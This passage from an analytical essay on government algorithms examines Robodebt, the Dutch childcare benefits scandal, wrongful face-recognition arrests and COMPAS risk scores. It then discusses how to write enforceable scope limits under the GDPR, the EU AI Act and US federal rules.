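Deference explains very little of the harm Robodebt caused. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the online phase. The projected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Caseworkers can't defer to output they never see, so training them in automation bias would have changed nothing. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a passage in which the commission called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm.

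Returning the work to staff would not have been enough, however. In the department's manual version of the scheme in 2015, staff also relied on the tax office's figures to raise a debt when somebody didn't reply. They were following the scheme's design, not neglecting a judgement their managers had asked them to make. The argument's third premise is therefore too narrow. It should cover any case in which nobody makes the finding, whether an official skips it or the procedure leaves it out.

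Mistakes were also very hard to correct. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. The department wrote to former recipients at addresses that were sometimes years out of date, and it deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. It asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts calculated by averaging, a total of 99,404. Some first heard about their debt from a debt collector.

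People who appealed sometimes won, but an appeal could correct one person's debt without changing the method that produced it. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, notes that the government kept the scheme going despite numerous tribunal decisions rejecting averaging as the basis for a debt.

### A change that Cabinet approved without seeing

Robodebt had the kind of formal approval that mission creep usually lacks. Cabinet's budget committee approved the proposal in March 2015. But the document given to ministers didn't mention averaging, and it claimed that the department's way of assessing income wouldn't change. A few months earlier, government lawyers had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation.

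The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people over these events and what followed. It concluded that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials in another department while they prepared the Cabinet submission. It concluded that a second official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. It found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four of corruption. It referred nobody for prosecution because criminal courts can't admit key statements the pair made to investigators.

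Koops's definition of function creep describes a transformation that people fail to perceive. In this case some officials did perceive it, and at least one kept the change from the people preparing the decision. Cabinet can't have weighed a change it didn't know about, so its vote doesn't count as the fresh decision a new use needs.

### What Robodebt took and what people got back

The government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, according to the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. It also took money from people's current benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

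Not all of these 433,000 people were false positives. When the department recalculated some of the debts from proper records, it found that some people owed less than they had already paid, while others owed at least that much. But the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for raising a debt from averaging alone, and this defect affected even the people whose debts turned out to be real. Similarly, Viktor, the invented claimant with undeclared cash income, lost his benefit although no one had made the finding that the council's rule required.

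The government withdrew the debts and promised to refund what it had collected. In 2021 the court approved a further settlement of A$112 million. The judge thought officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and the claimants used them to allege that officials had known or hadn't cared.

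Beach approved a second settlement in June 2026, under which the government will pay up to A$475 million in compensation. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) reports that the money is for about 125,000 registered claimants. People can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 if the government took money from them on an averaged debt and the amount taken was more than the recalculated debt. People whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount taken, and people who paid nothing, can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them a loss.

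Others can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers some people who became ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. Beach wrote of many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts.

Services Australia expects the fixed payments to go out between October 2026 and March 2027, and the individually assessed ones to begin in mid-2028, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*. Someone who received a wrong debt in 2016 may therefore wait twelve years for full compensation.

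Most of the harm in this case came from the change in how the department used averaging. Averaging would have been a crude but harmless way to choose which files an officer should read, but the department used it to establish debts and then made it very difficult for people to show that they didn't owe the money.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance towards childcare but must pay part of the cost themselves. The tax authority, which administered the allowance, used a risk model to help choose which applications staff should check. According to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020), the authority also treated dual nationality as a reason for suspicion.

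From 2012 the authority regarded parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or had not paid their full share. A parliamentary inquiry quoted by AP found that "an administrative error without malicious intent" could set off a fraud investigation. Parents then lost the allowance without learning why.

The repayment rule made these mistakes ruinous. Until 2019, the tax authority and the country's highest administrative court read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had not paid part of her own share could lose the allowance for the whole year.

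Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year. The allowance covers €10,000, and the parent should pay the other €2,000 but pays only €1,500. A proportionate rule would reclaim the allowance on the missing €500 of care, about €420. Under the all-or-nothing reading, she had to repay the full €10,000.

This parent did pay too little, so she was not a false positive. A perfectly accurate model would have flagged her, and an official who read every page of her file could have confirmed the shortfall and still demanded the full €10,000. The coercion was overbroad because it was too severe, and better software or more attentive staff would not have corrected that.

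The harsh rule accounts for the difference between €420 and €10,000, but how officials selected parents to investigate still mattered. Such a rule does more harm to groups that are investigated more often, so the use of nationality helped determine who suffered from it.

Appeals gave little protection either. A parent who didn't know why her allowance had stopped could hardly dispute the reasons, and for years the final appeals court accepted the authority's reading of the law. *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was “blind to the people”* (NL Times, 2024), reporting on a later inquiry, adds that digitisation and budget cuts had left people with less help completing forms. Many parents were financially ruined, and the article links the scandal to the removal of hundreds of children from their homes.

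The Dutch House of Representatives published the first inquiry's findings as *Unprecedented injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. DutchNews' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reported that at least 10,000 people had been labelled as fraudsters. That was an early count, and tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation. The government promised each affected family at least €30,000.

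### Arrests after a face-recognition match

Police use face-recognition software to compare a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs. The software returns the faces that look most similar, even if the suspect isn't in the database. A wrong match is tolerable as long as detectives use it only as a lead, because they can check where the person was during the crime and drop the lead if it proves wrong.

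In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The state police had matched a blurry security image to an old driving licence photo of him. They wrote in their report that the match was only an investigative lead and not probable cause, which is the level of evidence American police need to arrest someone.

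As a further check, the detective, Donald Bussa, had a security contractor look at six photographs, and the contractor picked out Williams. The contractor had only watched the video, and Bussa could have asked a witness to the theft instead. Police held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later.

Others have had similar experiences. Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in New Jersey in 2019 after a false match. In 2023, Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for about 11 hours over a carjacking. The victim himself had picked her photograph out of a set.

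A witness's identification adds less confirmation than it seems to. The software had already searched a large database for somebody who looked like the suspect, so the witness is largely recognising the same resemblance. To get from a weak lead to the certainty an arrest requires, detectives need a different kind of evidence, such as a phone record or a fingerprint.

Of the three cases, these arrests fit the argument best. The match was acceptable as a lead, but an arrest is a much heavier measure, and the police accepted the match in place of the investigation that should have followed it. That missing finding was the main cause of the wrongful arrests. Suspects also had no chance to correct the mistake beforehand, because police don't usually warn people before arresting them. Williams could hold the picture up beside his face only once he was in custody.

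Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people on a match alone, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. Publicised cases like these can't show how often false matches lead to arrests, since a suspect may never learn that the police used the software.

### What the cases change in the argument

The four premises describe one route to overbroad coercion, but the cases show others. Robodebt led to it without any official deferring to the system, and the Dutch repayment rule could ruin even a parent whom the authority had flagged correctly.

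The right remedy depends on these differences. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that staff generally not pursue a debt while someone is reviewing or disputing it. This would have helped Maya if she had objected, but not the people who never received the letter. A Dutch parent who really had underpaid would have gained only a delay. Helping that parent required the legislature or the courts to change the rule, as the courts eventually did.

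### Would officials coerce less without the software?

All three cases include a count of the people harmed when an organisation used a system, but none includes an estimate of how many people officials would have harmed without one. A judge with no risk score still has to decide whom to jail, and may rely on a hunch or on the defendant's manner. If judges detain more people without a score than with one, restricting its use could increase coercion.

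Angwin and colleagues describe two places that adopted scores to lock up fewer people. One of them, Virginia, began using a risk assessment statewide in 2002 when sentencing nonviolent offenders. In 2014, judges using it sent nearly half of these offenders to alternatives to prison. The state's prison population grew by 5% after 2005, compared with 31% in the previous decade.

Broward County, Florida, had overcrowded jails under a court-appointed monitor. In 2008, instead of building another jail, the sheriff's office decided to use COMPAS scores to identify defendants whom judges could safely release before trial. The system cost about $22,000 a year.

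These examples are good evidence that risk scores need not lead to more detention. When a score can only lead to release, its errors mostly leave people where they would have been without it. The heavier measure in the argument's second premise is then absent.

But a score used to choose whom to release also labels everyone else. Angwin and colleagues point out that a defendant may end up in prison because the assessment makes them ineligible for alternative treatment. In Broward, the recommended bond for two teenagers accused of taking a child's bicycle and scooter was $0. Judge John Hurley raised it to $1,000 each, and they spent two nights in jail. One had a high risk score and the other a medium one. Hurley couldn't remember whether the scores had influenced him.

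The figures also don't show that the scores caused the reductions. Nearly half of Virginia's eligible offenders avoided prison, but some would have avoided it without the tool, and crime rates and sentencing laws also affect how fast a prison population grows. In Broward, Hurley said he hadn't relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. Defendants there with higher scores spent slightly longer in jail before trial, but they may also have been poorer and less able to pay for their release.

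As a rough comparison, officers working without automated debts reviewed about 20,000 files a year, while Robodebt reached 433,000 people in a little over four years. The officers could only read so many files, which limited how many people they could pursue by mistake, even if their judgement was no better.

### The comparison that would settle it

A fair test would compare similar groups of people under the same laws, with officials seeing the score for one group and not for the other. It would count how many people officials detained in each group and for how long, instead of how often officials agreed with the software. It would also count missed court dates and new crimes, because a court can reduce detention by releasing everybody.

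Suppose judges detain 400 of 1,000 defendants without the score and 300 of another 1,000 with it. If the same number of defendants commit new crimes in both groups, using the score kept 100 people out of jail without reducing public safety. If there are 30 more crimes in the group with the score, somebody has to weigh them against the 100 people who stayed free, just as harms have to be weighed when setting the action threshold.

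Nobody can observe whether a man in jail would have committed a crime if the judge had released him, so researchers cannot count wrongful detentions one by one. But they can compare whole groups to determine whether a court could have detained fewer people without more crime.

The randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, described earlier, came close to this design and found that judges made errors at similar rates with and without the recommendation. It therefore gives little support to the idea that scores make judges much harsher or much better. But the trial assigned the recommendation case by case among people the police had already arrested, so it couldn't detect whether a system brings more people into the process, as Robodebt did.

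To detect that, researchers would have to assign the system to whole courts or offices at random and follow everyone in the areas they serve. They would need to do this for several years, since a new use may appear long after the original one has passed its test. Some offices should be allowed to use the score only to offer help or release people. Otherwise the study would compare unrestricted software with no software, and would not test the restricted use that Virginia and Broward County were trying to achieve.

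## What a scope limit contains and whether it holds

If an office may use a score only to offer help, that restriction needs to be written down in enough detail for someone to notice a breach. "For decision support only" is too vague because it fits almost any use.

### A limit for a benefits-fraud score

Nadia's council, the invented one whose software flags people who seem to have undeclared income, could write this:

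| Part | What the council writes |
|---|---|
| Question | How likely is it that this claimant had income in the past three months and didn't declare it? |
| Population | Current housing benefit claimants with regular monthly pay. Seasonal and self-employed workers are outside the limit, because the supplier's test left them out. |
| Permitted decision | Which claims a caseworker reviews first. |
| Forbidden uses | Stopping or cutting a benefit, evicting a tenant, assessing a job applicant, or passing the score to the police or a landlord. |
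| Heaviest action | A letter asking for payslips. The benefit continues, the claimant has 28 days to answer, and silence doesn't count as an admission. |
| Permitted users | The twelve caseworkers on the review team. They can't export the score, and it disappears from the file when the review ends. |
| Evidence for an extension | A test on the people, and for the decision, that the new use would involve. The council publishes the results before it votes. |
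| Expiry | Access ends after two years, or as soon as the supplier changes the model, unless the council votes to renew it. |
| Power to stop a breach | A reviewer who doesn't answer to the benefits office can switch off access the same day and cancel any decision that broke the limit. |

If the legal team asks for a login to help it choose whom to evict, the request is refused because the team is not on the list of permitted users and eviction decisions are a forbidden use. The team can still take a test to the council and ask for a vote, whereas mission creep happens without a new decision. The expiry date limits growth that nobody asks for. An unwanted use normally survives because continuing it takes no effort, but under this limit the system stops unless somebody argues for keeping it.

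Stating the score's question and population in the scope limit guards against context collapse. A caseworker can then see that the score doesn't apply to a fruit picker and doesn't measure whether a claimant is honest in general. The ban on exports matters just as much, because if someone pastes a score into an email, the email won't include the manual's definition.

The document can't stop Nadia from approving her flags without reading the files, but if she does, the worst Teresa can receive is a letter, which she can answer with a note from her employer about the late wages. A caseworker would need evidence from outside the score to stop anyone's benefit. The rule about silence exists because many people don't answer official letters, as the pilots for Robodebt, the Australian debt scheme, had already shown.

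This protection has a price. Viktor, who really is hiding income, will receive another month's benefit while the council waits for his payslips.

The evidence clause has to state what a test must show, because words like "validated" are too elastic. A 2018 California law required counties to use a "validated" tool in decisions about release before trial. Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020), in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, explain that validation under this law meant identifying and mitigating implicit bias. A tool could presumably do well on that and still predict badly. (Voters rejected the law in 2020, before it took effect.)

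### Purpose limitation in European data law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a general rule against mission creep, called purpose limitation. Under Article 5, organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", must not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes, and must be able to demonstrate that they comply.

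The GDPR's purpose limitation principle allows an organisation to reuse personal data for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one. Article 6(4) lists what the organisation should consider when judging compatibility: the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for the person, and any safeguards.

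Suppose Teresa's housing department honestly assessed whether the new use was compatible with the original one before giving her arrears score to its lawyers. The two purposes are linked, since both concern unpaid rent, and the data aren't especially sensitive. But Teresa's payment records were turned into a score so that someone could offer her help. Under the new use she could lose her home, and there is no meaningful safeguard. I expect most outsiders would call the new use incompatible.

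The regulation doesn't assign weights to the factors, and the department makes the first assessment itself. Kornweitz writes that it isn't always clear what makes a purpose incompatible or how anyone negotiates the question. The organisation can also avoid the test if the person consents to the new use, or if a law permits it as a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests.

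### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations can reply that their software only produces a score and somebody else decides.

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had reached her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but called the details a trade secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. She complained to the regional data protection commissioner in October 2018 and lost. A German court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score could count as a decision.

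In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that an agency makes a decision about a person when it calculates their credit score, if that score plays a determining role in whether they get a loan. The court set out three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. SCHUFA's software produced that result automatically, and the German court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, too low a score led to refusal in almost all cases.

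The court also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would then owe OQ no explanation of the logic behind her score, and the bank couldn't give her one because it didn't know the logic.

An agency in SCHUFA's position may therefore calculate such scores only under one of Article 22's exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The German court seriously doubted whether the national law on credit scoring qualified as such a law.

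According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, the ruling relied heavily on a factual finding about the banks. This makes it unusually relevant to automation deference, because a score's legal status depends on how its recipients use it, whatever the agency's contract calls it. The same score might not be a decision when sold to landlords who treat it as one consideration among many.

The finding is weaker as evidence, since a high rate of agreement with the score doesn't show that the banks were copying it, and the court didn't try to settle whether they were. This is probably the safer way to err for the applicant, because she has a right to an explanation whether or not the banks copied the score.

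It is less clear how the ruling helps Teresa when Nadia clicks "confirm". The court considered a case with three parties, in which one organisation sent a score to another. Nadia, however, works for the council that runs the software, and she does look at the screen. A lawyer for Teresa could argue that a click without a finding isn't human involvement, but would have to prove that Nadia clicked without making one.

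### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act deals with scope more directly. Most of what follows comes from the Act's text, as amended in July 2026, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or puts its own name on it, from the *deployer*, which uses it. The supplier of Teresa's arrears score is a provider, and the housing department is a deployer.

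The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as set out in the instructions, technical documents, sales materials and statements. Including sales materials and statements is sensible, because a supplier that writes "not for evictions" in the manual but promises fewer problem tenants in the brochure has arguably given its product both purposes.

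Article 5 bans some uses outright, including social scoring, which means evaluating people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

The first result resembles context collapse and mission creep, and the second is close to overbroad coercion. The ban would plausibly apply if a city combined library fines, noise complaints and late rent into a score and used it to allocate nursery places. Using Teresa's rent record to evict her for unpaid rent is different, because the contexts are related. She would have to argue that losing her home was disproportionate to two late payments, which sounds right but is a matter of judgement.

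The other relevant duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. High-risk areas include employment, education, essential public services, law enforcement and the administration of justice, so a benefits-fraud score would probably qualify.

Article 14 requires providers to supply such a system so that its overseers can understand its limits, override it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness would do little for Nadia, who already knows that a third of her flags are wrong. Article 26 is more useful to her because it requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A caseworker with nine minutes per claim and no payslips can fairly say that she lacks support. But the same article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and a council might use that to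 defend her caseload.

Under Article 25, a deployer who makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on the provider's duties, including the formal assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. If a tool for offering help isn't high-risk but a tool for evictions is, the housing department could no longer leave those duties to its supplier once it used the help tool for evictions.

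A gap may remain for systems that are high-risk from the start. A deployer of such a system becomes its provider by making a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change to the system. A department that gives its lawyers access hasn't obviously changed the system, even though it has changed how the score affects people. It may still be breaking the duty to follow the instructions, if those instructions cover evictions.

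Article 27 comes closest to requiring a written scope limit. Before first using a high-risk system, most public bodies must describe the process it will serve, how long and how often they will use it, who is likely to be affected, the risks to those people, the human oversight and the arrangements for complaints. They must also notify the regulator of the results. But the article doesn't require a list of forbidden uses or a limit on the action taken. When circumstances change, the body must update the information, which is a lighter duty than deciding again whether to use the system.

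### Which duties apply now

Hardly any of these high-risk duties are in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them a few days before they were due to begin.

| Rule | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 5, purpose limitation | In force |
| GDPR Article 22, automated decisions | In force |
| AI Act Article 5, social scoring | In force since 2 February 2025 |
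| AI Act Articles 14, 25, 26 and 27, for uses such as benefits, policing and courts | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties, for AI in products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain all four articles. The European Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR, but the EU's institutions were still negotiating those, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

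The Omnibus weakened one duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but are explicitly not required to guarantee any individual's level of knowledge.

Until December 2027, a European claimant who objects to a new use of her score will have to rely mainly on data protection law, or show that the use is bad enough to fall under a ban.

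### The American federal rules

The United States has no equivalent statute. The federal government's rules for its own agencies come from memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety.

For such systems, the memorandum requires testing before use, an impact assessment that states the intended purpose, continued monitoring, training for their operators, human oversight, and a way for people to appeal. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. National security systems are exempt.

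"Principal basis" is a better test than "sole basis", because an official can't escape it just by naming a second factor. The bigger problem is that the rules bind only federal agencies, so they would not have governed Wisconsin's judges, Chicago's police or UnitedHealth's reviewers. They are also an instruction from one part of the executive branch to the rest. The memorandum replaced one that was only a year old, and a later administration could replace it just as quickly.

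### Where limits give way

Many limits fail because breaking them has no consequences. This was true of Wisconsin's warning about COMPAS, the "lead only" label on the face-recognition match in Detroit and the disclaimer on NarxCare. In each case, someone reportedly went beyond the warning, which did not make anyone responsible for stopping them.

The AI Act turns one of these warnings into law. Police who use face recognition on recorded images to find a suspect may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output. Unlike a label on a report, this rule will be binding from December 2027. But the word "solely" allows a decision that is also based on a weak second confirmation, such as a witness picking the same lookalike from a set of photographs.

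Exceptions for security agencies create a different problem. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems to the extent that they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body uses them. Suppose a city's arrears score reaches an intelligence service that is looking for people in financial trouble to recruit or watch. The Act still covers the housing department's use of the score but not the intelligence service's, where the consequences are most serious and the tenant is least likely to hear about them. Kornweitz similarly argues that, in data law, the broad mandates of police and intelligence agencies let them override purpose limitation in the name of national security.

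Smaller exceptions can have the same effect. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, the AI Act prohibits acting on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to someone being detained.

There are good reasons for some secrecy, since an agency that published its exact criteria for identifying spies would help them avoid detection. But a judge or a parliamentary committee can still review a use in private, and the case for an exception is much stronger when someone outside the agency has the power to end it.

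### Green's argument about human reviewers

Both the AI Act and the American memorandum lean heavily on a person who oversees the system. Ben Green thinks this is a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 such policies and argued roughly as follows:

1. Policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
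2. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies expect.
3. So the condition doesn't remove the risk.
4. But it makes the algorithm look safe, and lets agencies and vendors pass the blame to the person.
5. So these policies help to legitimise flawed tools.

The fourth step shows that the problem goes beyond careless staff. A council that could never have won approval for software that stops benefits automatically might win it for software that "assists caseworkers". The rule meant to protect Teresa can therefore help get the software approved, and if Nadia then confirms a bad flag, it lets the council blame her by saying that she made the decision.

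The second premise is open to challenge because the call workers in Allegheny County and the judges in the trial of the Public Safety Assessment didn't simply copy their tools. People can sometimes oversee a tool reasonably well, at least when they have the case file and the freedom to disagree. Green could accept this and answer that few policies require either. The Allegheny result supports testing oversight in each office before trusting it, which is also part of his proposal.

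Reviewers can also hear from people who think the system is wrong. When the GDPR permits an automated decision because of a contract or consent, it gives the person a right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the outcome. A caseworker who handles twenty contested claims, each with a letter and payslips attached, is in a far better position to spot a wrong decision than one who has to approve fifty flags a day. This is probably the most useful kind of human oversight, but it misses everyone who doesn't complain.

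Green wants institutions to do the work that policies now assign to individual reviewers. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification before the agency could adopt the tool. Green isn't proposing to take people out of the process, which can be worse, as it was in Robodebt's online phase.

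This is better because it puts the burden on a council, which can refuse to buy software, rather than on Nadia, who can't. But it relies on the agency telling the truth. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt based on a document that left out income averaging, and a public vote on the same document would have been no better informed. Approval before adoption also can't catch a use that appears three years later, so Green's procedure would still need something like the expiry date and the power to stop use in the council's limit.

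### Comparing the ways to enforce a limit

Written warnings are easy to add, but in most known cases they have failed. Successes are less likely to be reported, such as when a doctor reads NarxCare's warning and then treats her patient properly. A fair estimate of how well warnings work would require giving them to some officials and withholding them from others. Until someone does that, it is reasonable to include warnings but not to rely on them for anything important.

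*Technical restrictions* have somewhat better support. Skitka's finding that side-by-side displays removed the preference for the machine is the closest evidence to an experimental test. The contrast between Los Angeles County's homelessness model, which couldn't impose a penalty, and Chicago's list, which every officer could open, also suggests that restrictions help, but these are single cases that differ in many other ways.

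Faddoul and colleagues propose a more ambitious restriction for pretrial release decisions. Their Handoff Tree attaches an error rate to every prediction. If the uncertainty is too high, the software makes no prediction and leaves the decision to the judge. They also hope that seeing the error rates will make judges more critical of recommendations to detain.

The Handoff Tree, a draft design, gives a prediction only when its confidence is high. This is a clever way to reduce deference in doubtful cases, because the judge has no prediction to defer to. In the remaining cases, judges could come to trust the software more than they should, but nobody knows whether they would, because the design is still a draft. Software also can't check everything that staff type into it. Faddoul and colleagues mention a San Francisco defendant whom the existing tool rated as low risk after a data entry error,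 and who committed a murder while on release.

No technical lock stops a person from writing a number down, and Chicago's old scores stayed in police databases after the models had gone.

The evidence on *expiry dates* is indirect. Chicago stopped using its models shortly after the federal grants ran out, which suggests that people reconsider a system when they have to find new money for it. But New York's fraud tool stayed in use after the emergency ended. An expiry date guarantees an occasion for a decision, but renewal can become a formality, as Sweden's recycled privacy assessments show.

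*Bans that courts can enforce* have changed what organisations do. Detroit's police accepted limits on face-recognition arrests in a settlement, and OQ's case changed the legal position of credit scoring across the EU. But the process can be slow. OQ waited more than five years for her answer, and some of Robodebt's victims are still waiting for compensation. An agreement also doesn't prove compliance, and it would be difficult to count the arrests that Detroit's police no longer make.

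A ban works best when a breach leaves evidence. A breach of the Wisconsin court's rule on COMPAS usually leaves none, because the rule depends on how much weight a judge gave the score. A rule that no eviction file may contain an arrears score is cruder, but an outsider can check it by opening the files. Limits should therefore forbid acts, such as opening, copying or attaching a score, rather than restrict how much weight someone may give it.

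Each of the four methods also makes up for weaknesses in the others. A restricted login prevents most casual misuse, and if misuse still occurs, a court can examine the log of who opened each score. From December 2027, high-risk systems in the EU will have to keep automatic logs, which deployers must store for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a tenant who first learns about her score in an eviction hearing a year later.

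### Models with no single purpose

All of this assumes that the council knowingly bought an assessment system. In a different scenario, the council has given its staff a general-purpose chatbot for drafting letters. Nadia is behind with her work, so she pastes in Teresa's file and asks how likely Teresa is to be hiding income. The chatbot answers "about 80%".

Nobody has tested that number, so its error rate is unknown, and no one can say which population it compares Teresa with. It might change if Nadia worded her question differently. Yet it looks much like the score from the council's fraud software, and producing it turned a writing aid into an automated assessment system in a few seconds.

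The developer's statement of purpose is little help in setting a scope limit. The AI Act describes a general-purpose system as one that can serve a variety of purposes, and a stated purpose such as "answering questions about documents" would cover both drafting a letter and judging a claimant. A developer could forbid the assessment of benefit claimants in its terms of use, and some such prohibitions are sensible. But the developer doesn't know which claimants the council sees, what evidence the caseworkers have or what happens after a flag. Someone would need those facts to write the limit's question, population and heaviest action.

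The Act shifts responsibility to the council if it gives a system a high-risk purpose. Article 25 expressly includes general-purpose systems, so a council that repurposes one in this way becomes its provider from December 2027. The original developer must normally cooperate by supplying documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the council with all of a provider's duties and little of the information it needs to carry them out. It is also unclear whether one caseworker's question changes the system's intended purpose, or whether the council has to adopt the practice first.

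The council therefore has to set its own limit. The simplest is to forbid staff to ask the chatbot for any judgement about a named person, and to check a sample of the logs. If the council wants such assessments, it should fix the wording of the question and the documents that go with it, and test them with the current model on old claims whose outcomes it knows. The results apply only to that combination, so the permission should end automatically when the council moves to a new version of the model.

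### Do strict limits block good uses?

Suppose someone in Nadia's office notices that the fraud software also identifies people whose income has fallen and who could claim more than they do. Writing to them would be kind, but the council's limit lets the office use the score to answer only one question. Every month of delay costs poor people money they are entitled to.

That drawback is real, and a limit that treats all extensions alike will impose it needlessly. The council could instead match the procedure to the most serious action an extension would allow. For an offer that people can ignore, a small test, one signature and an expiry date on the permission might be enough. For anything that takes away money, a home or liberty, the council should require the full test and a public vote. A temporary permission could also cover emergencies, as long as it expires automatically.

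Someone has to check that the offer is harmless, which Chicago's offers of services were not. The council's letter about unclaimed benefits would be a worse idea if replying triggered a fraud review.

Scope limits need exceptions for research and audits, which often have to use a system in ways its maker never intended. The audit of the health-risk score by Obermeyer and colleagues, for instance, needed data on race. The GDPR treats further processing for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added to the AI Act, lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and no other data would do.

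Article 4a requires the organisation to delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, and no other party may have access to them. These conditions prevent an audit from becoming a new source of mission creep. They also appear to exclude independent researchers, so a council that relied on Article 4a would check its own score for bias with nobody else able to look at the same data.
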